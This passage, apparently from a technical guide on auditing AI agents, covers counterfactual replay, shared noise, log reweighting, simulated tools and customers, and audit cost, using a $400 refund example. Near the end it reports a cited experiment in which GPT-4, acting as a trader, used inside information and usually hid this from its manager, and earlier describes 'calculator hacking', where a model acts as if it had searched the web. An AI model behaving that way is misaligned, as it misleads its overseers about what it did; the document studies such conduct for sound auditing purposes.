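In the refund example, log 0.6 is about 0.41 higher than log 0.4. Under the old prompt, the agent refunds unless the noise for escalating is at least 0.41 higher than the noise for refunding. Under the new prompt, it refunds only if the noise for refunding is at least 0.41 higher. The old condition holds in 60% of draws, and both conditions hold in 40%. With shared Gumbel noise, the run would therefore still have ended in a refund with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

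If the new prompt came with fresh, independent noise, the probability would be 0.4. The two probabilities alone allow a wider range. If the chance of a refund is p under the old prompt and q under the new one, then

max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) ≤ P(would still refund, given that it did) ≤ min(1, q/p)

which here runs from 0 to 2/3. Each assumption implies something different about 100 similar cases:

| Assumption about chance | Of 60 runs that refunded, still refund | Of 40 that escalated, now refund | Refunds under the new prompt |
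|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel noise | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Independent noise | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Opposite extreme | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The last column is the only one that an experiment can measure, and it is the same in every row.

An ordinary-looking sampler could produce even the opposite extreme. Suppose the software lays the options along a line from 0 to 1, with the most likely first, and draws a number to pick one. Refunding takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.6 under the old prompt, and escalating takes up that same stretch under the new one, so every number that used to produce a refund now produces an escalation. If the software instead kept the options in a fixed order, the answer would again be 2/3.

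### Why the log can't settle it

Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, which means that different answers fit all possible data equally well. Oberst and Sontag show that the problem gets worse with more options. In this version of their example, only the labels are changed:

| Action | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 0.25 | 0 |
| Refund $400 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
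| Escalate | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Refund $100 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The agent refunded $400. If the sampler lays the actions along the line in the order shown, the same random number would certainly have led it to escalate under the new probabilities. If the sampler swaps the last two actions, that number would certainly have led it to refund $100. Shared Gumbel noise instead gives a 77% chance that it would still have refunded $400 and a 23% chance that it would have refunded $100.

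Gumbel noise has the advantage of ruling out odd results like the switch to escalating, where escalating became less likely under the new probabilities and the $400 refund did not. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. The outcome can change to another option only if that option became more likely relative to the one that occurred. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model that picked A when A had a 60% chance and B had 40% would also have picked A at 70% and 30%.

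This rule is reasonable, but it is an assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice partly by precedent, since psychologists have modelled human choices as noisy comparisons since the 1920s. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that stability needs its own justification in each application and sometimes permits the kind of result it was meant to exclude.

A company that saved its sampler's code and random state could compute what that program would have produced from the new prompt. But two shops could run agents with identical probabilities and get opposite verdicts on the same refund because their samplers list the options in different orders, so this is a poor basis for deciding whether the old prompt was to blame. The saved state provides the random numbers, but having them doesn't establish that keeping them fixed is the right meaning of "the same luck".

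### When the texts drift apart

The refund example has a single choice, while an agent's run contains thousands. To share noise across a whole run, we have to match each random draw in the old text to a draw in the new one, and these matches soon stop making sense.

Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The second sentence came out the same, but the third diverged partway through. In the original, Lyra reaches a golden island and loses everything, while Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. Shared noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, here and in a larger test with 4,000 regenerated answers. But once the wording differs, noise that helped determine the choice between "gold" and "jewels" in the original may instead affect the choice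 between two verbs.

If the new prompt makes the agent write even one extra word, every later draw from a single seeded sequence shifts by at least one place. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by tying each draw to its turn, its line and its position in the line, so that the runs realign at the next line. For search agents they trained to answer questions, the correlation between the outcomes of paired runs was 0.57 with this method and 0.29 with one seed per run.

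Both ways of assigning noise sample correctly from the same model, but they can give different paired runs. The choice between them is a convention, like the order of options on the line. The paired run has been described as an exact answer to what the original run would have done, but it depends on this choice.

Even when noise is perfectly aligned, reusing it can preserve the number of the option an agent chose rather than what that option meant. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Shared noise makes "2" more likely in the second scene, which can make a cautious agent look reckless. If the new scene offers an option that the old one lacked, there is no noise to reuse for it.

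Pona and colleagues propose carrying over the meaning of the choice, such as "cautious", and picking an action that fits. In one test, they altered a model so that it wrote women's biographies instead of men's. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with shared token noise and in 4% with their method. The method needs only samples from the model, so it could work with a hosted model. However, it preserves profession because the researchers chose to preserve it. An auditor who decided that "generous" was the trait to carry over from the $400 refund would be assuming much of the answer.

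Agents also depend on chance outside the model. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, apply Pearl's three steps to an agent that configures a mobile network. They reuse the model's saved noise and use a simulator to infer the network's hidden conditions from its recorded behaviour. Their estimates of data speeds under a changed request had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the whole system with the new request. They could measure these errors because their "real" network was an emulator that they could rerun with the same seed, which isn't possible with a customer or a payment provider.

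On hosted models, the comparison fails even when the prompt is unchanged. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran customer-service episodes on one such model, 52 of 56 model calls had already diverged from the original run, leaving about one comparable call per episode. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly.

### What shared noise is good for

Sharing noise is still useful for measuring effects on a class of runs. The technique is called common random numbers, and simulation researchers used it long before language models. The auditor runs continuations in pairs, one with the old prompt and one with the new. Both continuations in a pair get the same noise, and each pair gets different noise.

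The average difference is the same with or without sharing, but it varies less:

variance with shared noise = (1 − ρ) × variance with independent noise

where ρ measures how far the two outcomes in a pair rise and fall together. For the refund, independent pairs have a variance of 0.48 (0.6 × 0.4 for each prompt). With shared Gumbel noise, the outcomes differ in only 20% of pairs, always in the same direction, and the variance falls to 0.16. Measuring the 20-point effect to within 10 points would take about 185 independent pairs but only about 62 with shared noise.

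Real agents gain less because their runs diverge. In Surio and colleagues' experiment, a correlation of 0.57 removed a little over half of the variance. They also checked 1,036 decisions against estimates based on 128 continuations each. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, an existing method with independent noise got the direction of the effect wrong 21.7% of the time, while theirs got it wrong 6.9% of the time. The correlation was highest for decisions that made little difference, whose effects are the hardest to measure.

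Poor alignment makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias it. When the researchers made the search tool return random passages some of the time, the correlation fell to 0.36, but the estimates were still right on average. An auditor can therefore use the method without assuming that shared noise shows what a particular run would have done. But the method requires control of the sampler, which rules out most hosted models. Shah leaves it out of his tool because it is hard to apply once the agent's conversations diverge.

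### Blaming a change for one refund

With refund rates of 60% under the old prompt and 40% under the new one, the chance that the new prompt would have prevented this particular refund is anywhere from 1/3 to 1. It is 33% with shared Gumbel noise and 60% with independent noise, so whether prevention was more likely than not depends on which noise the auditor assumes. The auditor should report that the new prompt lowers the refund rate by 20 percentage points and give the whole range for the single case.

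The range is narrower when the effect is very large or very small. If the new prompt cut the chance of a refund from 95% to 5%, the probability that it would have prevented this one is at least 94.7%, whatever one assumes about the noise. If it cut the chance only from 95% to 90%, the probability is between 5% and 11%. These limits assume the rates are known, but the auditor can only estimate them from a limited number of continuations. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) calculates limits that allow for both kinds of uncertainty, in systems where each action leads to the next state with some probability.

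Some claims about a single run need no assumption about noise because nothing random happens between the change and the result, so exact replay is enough to show that a fixed $100 limit would have blocked this payment.

Counterfactuals for single runs can also help an investigator choose which cases to examine. Oberst and Sontag tested a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Standard estimates rated the policy better than the original treatment, although it was actually worse. Their method picked out the 10% of patients who had died but would probably have lived under the new policy, according to the model. In one such case, all five counterfactual runs ended with the patient going home, because the policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The model had no data on blood sugar, so all five runs were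 wrong, but a doctor who checked the patient's chart could have found the flaw.

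## Can logs or simulated environments replace a live continuation?

An auditor needs live continuations to learn how often the refund agent would overpay after reading the new policy page. These require the original model, a restored shop and a customer who answers, some of which may be too expensive or no longer exist. Evaluators therefore often reconstruct the rest of a run from logs, or use a language model to simulate the missing tools, customers or web pages. Logs stop being useful soon after the agent does something new. Simulations can be useful only where someone has checked them against real tools or people.

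### Splicing logs together

Splicing is common in tests of routers, programs that send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. An evaluator collects each model's answer to each question once, then scores a router by looking up the answers from the models it picks. This works for single questions, because the question is the same whichever model answers it. But an agent's actions determine what it reads next. If a cheaper model takes over the refund run at step 2 and skips the policy page, the recorded decision at step 3 no longer fits the run, because it came from a model that had read the page.

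*The Replay Gap* measured this problem in about 900 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It used two open models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B. One model first worked on each task to the end. Then either the other model or, as a control, the same one resumed the run from points 30% and 70% of the way through.

The table compares the actions after each restart with those in the original run. Edit distance is the number of edits needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Logged states count as valid until the first action that differs.

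| Original model | Restart point | Edit distance, same model | Edit distance, other model | Valid logged states, same model | Valid logged states, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27% | 3% |
| Small | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 63% | 34% |
| Large | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 74% | 8% |
| Large | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, the first action differed in 74% of cases when the larger model took over and 77% when the smaller one did. In the controls, it differed in 35% and 6%.

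A log can be a poor guide even to the same model's next run. At temperature zero, the small model departed from its own earlier run in 90% to 96% of control continuations, and the large model did so in 50% to 53%. Rounding and batching can cause these departures. The small model's numbers were compressed in the FP8 format and the large model's in AWQ, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show which format is more stable.

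Restoration errors probably don't explain the divergence. Of 11,702 re-executed actions, all but one gave the recorded return code. A return code mainly shows whether a command succeeded, so this is a weaker check than comparing files, but any hidden restoration error would also have affected the controls. The 3% and 8% figures may be too low, because commands with the same effect but different wording were counted as different. But the same rule applied to the controls, which matched the log for much longer.

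The study then tested splicing directly by using the new model's own logged run on a task to predict the result of switching to it. The predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. Splicing missed all three switches that succeeded and predicted two successes that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have missed the same three successes but gotten the other two cases right.

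Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The original runs solved at most 3% of tasks, and the study used one harness and 30 tasks per set of runs. It reports that none of 359 control continuations changed a task's outcome, but few successes could have turned into failures. The evidence that actions diverge is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the agent succeeding. Nobody has yet shown how badly splicing would misjudge routers for more capable agents.

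### Reweighting logged runs

Another method keeps each logged run whole but counts some runs more than others. In the earlier example, a clearer prompt would cut the agent's refunds from 60 to 40 in every 100 cases, with the rest escalated. The auditor gives each logged refund a weight of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and each escalation a weight of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The weighted totals are 40 refunds and 60 escalations, the correct totals for the new prompt, and the auditor gets them without any new runs.

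Statisticians call this importance sampling. For a run with several actions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history before action aₜ, and π_new and π_old are the new and old versions of the agent. The tools' behaviour cancels out because the tools respond to a given action the same way whichever version takes it.

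Multiplying many ratios makes the weights very unequal, so a few runs dominate the estimate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, measures this with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

This is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. In the example with one decision, it is 86 out of 100. Now suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently at each step with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical ratio lies between about 0.6 and 1.6. The variances add up, reaching 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 over 50 steps. If the total is roughly normally distributed, the effective share of the runs is e^−12.5:

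| Steps in the run | Effective runs per million logged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 779,000 |
| 10 | 82,000 |
| 20 | 6,700 |
| 50 | 4 |

The problem can be just as severe with real data. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, weighted 500 recorded courses of treatment to see how a language model's treatment choices would have compared. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one record carried two-thirds of the total weight. Capping extreme ratios, which affected 47% of steps, didn't prevent this. The paper's own estimate came from a fitted model of outcomes, so the effective sample size doesn't directly measure that estimate's reliability.

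*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more logs doesn't help if the old agent never takes the action in question. The problem is worse for text because there are so many possible wordings, and one model may give almost no probability to what another would write. Estimating from logs also requires the probability of each recorded action under both versions of the agent, which an outside auditor of a hosted model may not have.

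Reweighting can't show the effect of the edited policy page either. The tools' behaviour cancels out of the formula only if it is the same with and without the edit. A run in which the agent read the old page could not have happened after the edit, so its weight is zero. Logs from after the edit contain the new page, but they come from other customers with other complaints.

### Letting a model play the tools

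When a continuation makes a request that isn't in the log, a simulator can supply the response. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "text world model" for a system that takes a situation and an action and predicts the result as text, such as a web page or a customer's reply. Developers can build one by training a language model on recorded examples, giving an existing model instructions and examples, or having a model write a program that acts as the environment. A program is easier to inspect and follows the same rules every time, but developers must be able to state those rules, so a program would suit the shop's refund tool but not its customers.

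Some simulators use logs wherever they can. *Firefly* (2026), a system for producing training data for agents, looks up each tool call in a store of real responses. If there is no match, a language model looks for a similar stored call that means the same thing, such as a search for "refund" instead of "refunds". If there is none, the agent gets an error. 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-identical to real ones. In an audit, an artificial error could change the result, because an agent that can't open a page may escalate the case. It is safer to stop that continuation and record its outcome as unknown.

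A simulator is much more accurate when it has the code of the system it replaces. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a language model stood in for the services that a program calls. It passed 93% of the tests when given the services' source code and 18% without it. Replaying recordings and other fixed methods passed at most 7%.

Access to the code isn't always enough when an action changes data. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models the current state of a system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's response and the resulting changes. All seven models were nearly perfect at recognizing when nothing should change, but did much worse when something should. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

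| Changes to the stored data | Response text correct | Resulting data correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

A simulated tool can therefore return the right response and still leave the wrong data behind. Suppose it returns "refund issued" to the refund agent but doesn't update the order. If the agent looks up the order again, it will find no refund and may issue a second one. The auditor would then blame the agent for the simulator's mistake.

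The main results come from models that answered without reasoning first. The test also required an exact match, even for details a model might be unable to infer, such as times. The scores may therefore understate how useful a simulator can be. But if the auditor already has the tool's code and a copy of the database, running the code is better than asking a model to predict what the tool would do.

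### How errors build up

A simulator's errors accumulate over a run, just as token flips do. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 50 responses in a run will be correct only 61% of the time, and a 5% chance of error lowers that to 8%. Mistakes also tend to cause further mistakes, because later responses must be consistent with earlier ones.

Li and colleagues describe several ways to measure a simulator's accuracy. The simplest is the share of predicted states that exactly match the real ones. Small trained models score around 99% on some text games, but lower on open-ended tasks such as web shopping. Another measure, the consistency ratio, is the share of runs successful in the simulator that also succeed in the real environment. A more recent measure is whether the agent would take the same next action after the simulated response as after the real one.

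The last measure is especially relevant to an audit. A simulated policy page that matched the real one almost word for word but omitted the $100 limit would score well on text similarity, even though the limit matters most to the decision.

An auditor can test simulated tools on calls whose real results are known. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated personal apps, reconstructs the state before each recorded call, gives it to the simulator and compares the simulated response with the real one. Without the reconstructed state, a simulator with correct logic might fail because a customer's record was missing. The refund auditor could apply the same test to calls from the shop's ordinary runs, which would give the simulator something like a replay certificate. The test provides weaker evidence about unusual requests, which are the ones most likely to need simulating.

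Changing how the simulator generates responses may reduce some errors. Liu, Xiong and colleagues train a model on logged runs to predict each tool response as a whole rather than one token at a time, so a wrong early token can't cause errors in the rest. The real agent reads the prediction and chooses its next action. They report that the method ranks agents accurately, but errors in one response can still affect later steps. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the estimated failure rates are right.

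### Simulated customers

Simulated customers are harder to check than simulated tools because there is no code to run and no single right reply. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They also ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

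Simulated customers were generally easier to serve than people. They gave more information at once, stayed polite and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small test, telling one model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behavior more like theirs but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6.

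The choice of simulator alone can change a result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four models used to simulate the customer. An auditor who tested two versions of the refund agent with different simulated customers could mistake the simulator's effect for a difference between the versions.

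Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. In the same study, the agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On moderately difficult tasks, it did better with simulated customers, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 39.0% with people. How the researchers chose the hardest tasks may explain part of the gap on those tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task would fail all five about one time in six.

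Simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulation that looks accurate for the average customer could therefore be misleading about the customer in a particular incident.

A task's score can also hide a simulator's mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent may get full marks without doing part of the job. An auditor should therefore read some of the simulated conversations, not just count their outcomes.

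### Company forecasts from past conversations

OpenAI uses past ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model will behave, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It removes everything after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. This avoids the main problem with splicing, because the method uses nothing from the log after that message.

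The test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used about 1.3 million conversations. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For the GPT-5.4 release, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. They did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations. Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Using an older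 model's conversations contributed much less to the errors.

Agents that use many tools need a simulated environment. OpenAI couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the harm the test was meant to predict. It therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate tool responses for coding agents, drawing on about 120,000 internal runs. GPT-5.4 had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when GPT-5.4 lacked this extra information and 49.5% of the time when GPT-5.4 had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

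This is an impressive result, but a response can look real and still be wrong. The second model might also accept a simulated policy page with an incorrect $200 limit. Read-only access also has a drawback for an audit of a past run, because the simulator would get today's policy page instead of the old one.

DoorDash, a delivery company, tests its support chatbot with simulated customers based on past conversations and stand-ins for tools such as the refund service. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) reports that 46% of 302 simulated conversations about order status were passed to a human, compared with 44% of 175 real ones. The simulations took five minutes, while the real conversations took seven hours.

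This is the company's own account, and it covers one feature of the chatbot. With so few conversations, the 95% margin of error on the two-point difference is about nine points. Similar totals also don't show that the same customers would have reached a human. In one simulated conversation DoorDash published, a customer asks for an $18 refund and the chatbot gives store credit instead. The customer objects once, then thanks the chatbot and asks where the credit is valid. Many real customers would probably have argued longer.

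### The refund with the new policy page

The auditor can test the new policy page without simulating it, because both versions of the text are available. The agent restarts just before it opens the policy and gets the new page. AI Engineer's *Your Agents Need a Save Button* (2026), the write-up of a talk by a vendor of replay software, demonstrates this on a support agent. With a different policy, the agent answered the customer directly instead of passing the case to a human. The demonstration used one run for each version and no control continuation, so the change could be due to chance.

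Most of the refund environment can also be real, so the auditor needs to simulate only when the agent asks the customer something new or opens a page that nobody saved. Asking the real customer now wouldn't show what they would have said then, because they already have the $400.

The auditor can often limit how much the result depends on the simulated customer. Suppose the auditor runs 50 continuations with the new page. The agent overpays immediately in 4, refuses or stays within the limit in 34, and asks the customer a question in the other 12. Whatever the customer would have replied, the agent overpays in 4 to 16 of the 50 continuations, or 8% to 32%.

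If the agent overpays in 45 of 50 control continuations with the old page, the new page clearly made a difference, and the auditor can show this without a simulated customer. If it overpays in only 18 of 50, the answer depends on those 12 conversations. The auditor should then try several simulated customers, including one who argues, and have people play the customer in some continuations. If the result changes with the customer, the auditor should report the range instead of a single rate.

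## Which method should an auditor use for which question?

An auditor should usually start with the method that can answer the question using the fewest resources. Exact replay needs the fewest, and counterfactual simulation usually needs the most.

| | Exact replay | Causal replay | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | What happened, and what did the program do with each reply? | How often does the agent do this from here, and what changes that? | What might have followed where neither the record nor the restored system has an answer? |
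| What the company must have recorded | Every boundary result in order, and the program version | The model's full input at the chosen step, its version and settings, and the earlier actions | The same, plus real examples for building and testing the stand-in |
| What the auditor must be able to restore | The program | The model, tools, data and clock at that step | Everything the stand-in doesn't replace |
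| Main assumption | The record is complete and true | The restored state behaves like the original | The stand-in responds as the real customer or tool would have |
| Typical error | Repeating a gap or false entry without noticing | Crediting a change with what chance or restarting did | Mistaking the simulator's habits for the agent's |
| Cost | No model calls | One call for each remaining step of each continuation, and the same again for controls | The same, plus calls for the stand-in and the work of testing it |
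| Strongest claim | "Given this reply, the program sent $400 without checking the limit" | "From this state the agent overpays about 90% of the time, and about 20% with the new page" | "If customers answer like this, the agent overpays in 8% to 32% of runs" |

Many audits will mix the methods, and a mixed result is only as reliable as its least reliable part. Suppose a continuation uses the original model in a restored shop, but a simulated customer answers one question. Everything after that answer depends on the simulator, so the auditor should treat the continuation as a simulation from that point on.

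### The refund, question by question

The auditor only has to read the log to find out which policy text the agent read and what amount it sent. Exact replay also shows what the shop's program did with the model's decision, such as whether it compared $400 with the limit. The payment provider can confirm that the money moved.

Exact replay can also test whether a $100 cap would have blocked the $400 payment, though not what the agent would have tried next.

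Causal replay is the method for finding out whether the agent would overpay again. If the agent overpays in 45 of 50 continuations from just before step 3, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Shah recommends scoring outcomes with a fixed rule, because a model that judges outcomes adds errors of its own. In this case, the rule could be "any refund above $100". Shah's tool doesn't cover real tools with side effects, so the auditor has to supply a test payment system.

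If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor can look for similar complaints in the shop's logs and count how often the agent overpaid. This is weaker evidence because the other customers wrote different complaints and bought different things, but it comes from the same model.

To find which step changed the outcome, the auditor redraws several steps and compares the results. To find out whether the new policy page or another model would have helped, the auditor changes that one thing and runs control continuations without the change. Both tests estimate how often an outcome occurs in runs like this one. If the managers want to know whether a clearer prompt would have prevented this particular refund, the auditor should give them a range of probabilities, which is narrow only when the prompt has a very large or very small effect.

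An auditor needs counterfactual simulation to estimate what the customer would have said to an offer of $100. The simulation is worth the effort only if the agent consults the customer often enough for the replies to change the conclusion.

The managers may also ask whether the refund was justified. None of the three methods can answer that. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from events that influenced it. A tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. The customer's complaint may have influenced the decision to refund $400, and causal replay can measure that influence. But the policy page set a limit of $100, so it didn't support the decision, and the auditor can see that by reading the page.

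Finally, the shop will want to know whether other customers were affected. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* illustrates this kind of incident review with an invented case. A trading agent reads an altered headline and concludes that a stock has been upgraded. It stores the belief that the company's outlook is good and buys shares on two later days. A reviewer traces the loss back to the headline, then works forward to every order that relied on the belief, and leaves an unrelated bond trade alone.

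If the shop's policy page had contained an error for a week, the auditor would search the logs for every run that read the faulty version, then replay a sample of those runs. This works only if each log entry identifies the version of the page. None of the trading agents in the survey records which later decisions relied on which stored belief.

### What replaying costs

When an auditor redraws a step, the model has to run once for that step and once for each step after it. Redrawing every step of a run with n steps, using K continuations each time, therefore takes about

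K × n² / 2

model calls, if the continuations are about as long as the original run. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's benchmark averaged 66 steps. With five continuations for each step, that is 66² × 5 / 2, or about 10,900 calls, while exact replay of the same run takes none. The calls in their study averaged about 12,400 tokens of input, so the whole test would read roughly 135 million tokens.

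Even then, the answers would be rough. If all five continuations from a step end badly, the true chance of a good outcome could still be as high as 45%. Using 20 continuations lowers that limit to 14% but raises the number of calls to about 43,600. Doubling the length of the run increases the number of calls as much as quadrupling the number of continuations does.

Testing one chosen step takes much less computing. Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations. These averaged about six steps each, partly because the models they tested usually chose to change a late step. At that length, five continuations with a correction and five controls take about 60 calls. Their agents were small models, and they estimate that each test would take 10 to 100 times as much computing with a frontier model.

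Dividing the blame among steps with Shapley values takes far more calls, because Shah's method runs new continuations for every random order of the steps. For a 66-step run with five continuations at each stage, a single order takes about as many calls as redrawing every step, and a hundred orders take more than a million. An auditor should first narrow the search to a few suspect steps. Two steps, such as the proposal and the review of a refund, have only four combinations to test.

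Cost is hardly a concern for the five-step refund run. Fifty continuations from the decision need at most 150 calls, and a control with the old policy page needs about the same. Simulation adds a call for each tool reply a model generates, so a continuation in which a model simulates every tool takes roughly twice as many calls. Testing the simulator costs more, and may require paying people to play customers.

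### Choosing which steps to test

In a long run, the auditor can use binary search. The auditor restarts the agent from the middle step, and if most continuations end well, the damage came later, so the next restart is halfway through the second half. Six or seven restarts are enough for 66 steps. With 20 continuations per restart, the search takes about 1,400 calls if the damage came late and about 6,600 if it came early, compared with 43,600 for testing every step. The search works well when one step did most of the damage. If the chance of success fell gradually, the search finds only the step where the success rate dropped below the auditor's chosen threshold.

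An auditor can also predict which events matter before replaying any. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, published in June 2026, tested this on 163,815 events, such as messages, memory writes and tool calls, from 37 families of traces. A reference procedure removed one event at a time and recalculated the run to see how much changed. A small statistical model then learned to rank events using 13 features, including how many events were connected to each one and how long its content stayed in memory.

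On families of traces not seen in training, the ranker's top five picks included 93% of the events the reference procedure rated highest. An earlier formula with fixed feature weights found 73%. Random picks found 45%, so the traces can't have had many candidates. By comparison, five random picks in a 66-step run would cover less than 8% of the steps.

This is a promising way to decide what to test first, but three gaps limit its use in an audit. The reference procedure was deterministic, so the study doesn't show whether the ranker can predict effects when a live model samples its decisions again. The procedure only removed events, whereas an auditor often wants to replace one, such as the old policy page. Most of the traces came from converted question-answering, maths, summarization and programming datasets, not from agents in commercial use.

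The reference score counted changes in the path and the stored data as well as in the outcome. An event could therefore rank highly because it changed the wording of many later messages, even if the agent would have paid $400 anyway.

An auditor who trusts the ranking completely will never discover where it is wrong. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, address this problem while training agents that search for evidence. They predict the effect of every action, replay a random selection and use the results to correct the predictions:

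estimate = d + (S / q) × (D − d)

Here d is the predicted effect, q is the probability of choosing the action for replay, and D is the effect found by replaying it. S is 1 if the auditor replays the action and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predicted effect is 0.1, the true effect is 0.5, and the chance of a replay is one in four. Without a replay, the estimate stays at 0.1. If a replay finds 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.7. The estimate is 0.5 on average, which is correct, but a single step can't change a probability by 1.7.

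The method therefore suits an auditor who wants to know the average effect of a step, such as reading the policy page, across thousands of refunds. It is poor at estimating the effect of one step in one run. The auditor also has to finalize the predictions before seeing the replays, record the selection probabilities and restore each state exactly.

In a test environment where Meng and colleagues could calculate the true effects, the typical error was 0.116 with predictions alone and 0.067 after correction. Replaying every action with the same probability gave a slightly smaller error, 0.065, than concentrating on the actions that mattered most for training. A simple random sample seems just as good for an audit, and it's easier to defend if someone disputes the findings.

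### Where replay fits among audit evidence

Auditors already have a vocabulary for these methods. They inspect records, repeat a procedure themselves (which they call re-performance), and ask outsiders such as a bank to confirm a figure. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applies the same categories to trading agents and grades evidence by where it comes from, how it supports the claim and whether anyone could have altered it. From weakest to strongest, the grades look like this for the refund:

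| Grade | Evidence about the refund | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Its statement that the customer qualified for an exception | The reason may be false or incomplete |
| Internal records | The logged policy text and the $400 call | The harness may have left something out or changed it |
| Re-performance | An exact replay, or fifty continuations from the decision | The record or the restored state may be faulty |
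| Inspection of the model | Token probabilities or internal activity at the decision | It needs data that closed providers may not release |
| Outside confirmation | The payment provider's record of $400 | It shows that the money moved, not why |

This order usefully ranks evidence by its independence from the agent, but higher-grade evidence isn't always more relevant. The payment provider's record is the best evidence of the amount, but the auditor can't use it to find the step that went wrong. Re-performance also depends on the grade below it. If the harness replaced the policy text before logging it, all fifty continuations will start from the wrong text.

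The survey's trading example shows why outside confirmation is worthwhile. The agent's books show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because the broker filled only 800 of the last 1,000 shares ordered. Replaying the agent's decision to buy would not reveal the difference.

The agent's own account ranks last because the model can write a plausible reason even if that reason played no part in the decision. In one experiment that the survey cites, researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader and gave it inside information. In most runs it traded on that information, and it usually hid this when reporting to its manager. In another experiment, on financial classification tasks, the inputs that models said mattered didn't match the ones that drove their answers.

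An agent's explanation of its own action is still useful as a hypothesis. If the refund agent wrote that it paid because the customer had waited so long, the auditor can shorten the wait in the complaint, run fifty continuations and compare them with controls. If the agent overpays just as often, the wait probably wasn't the reason.

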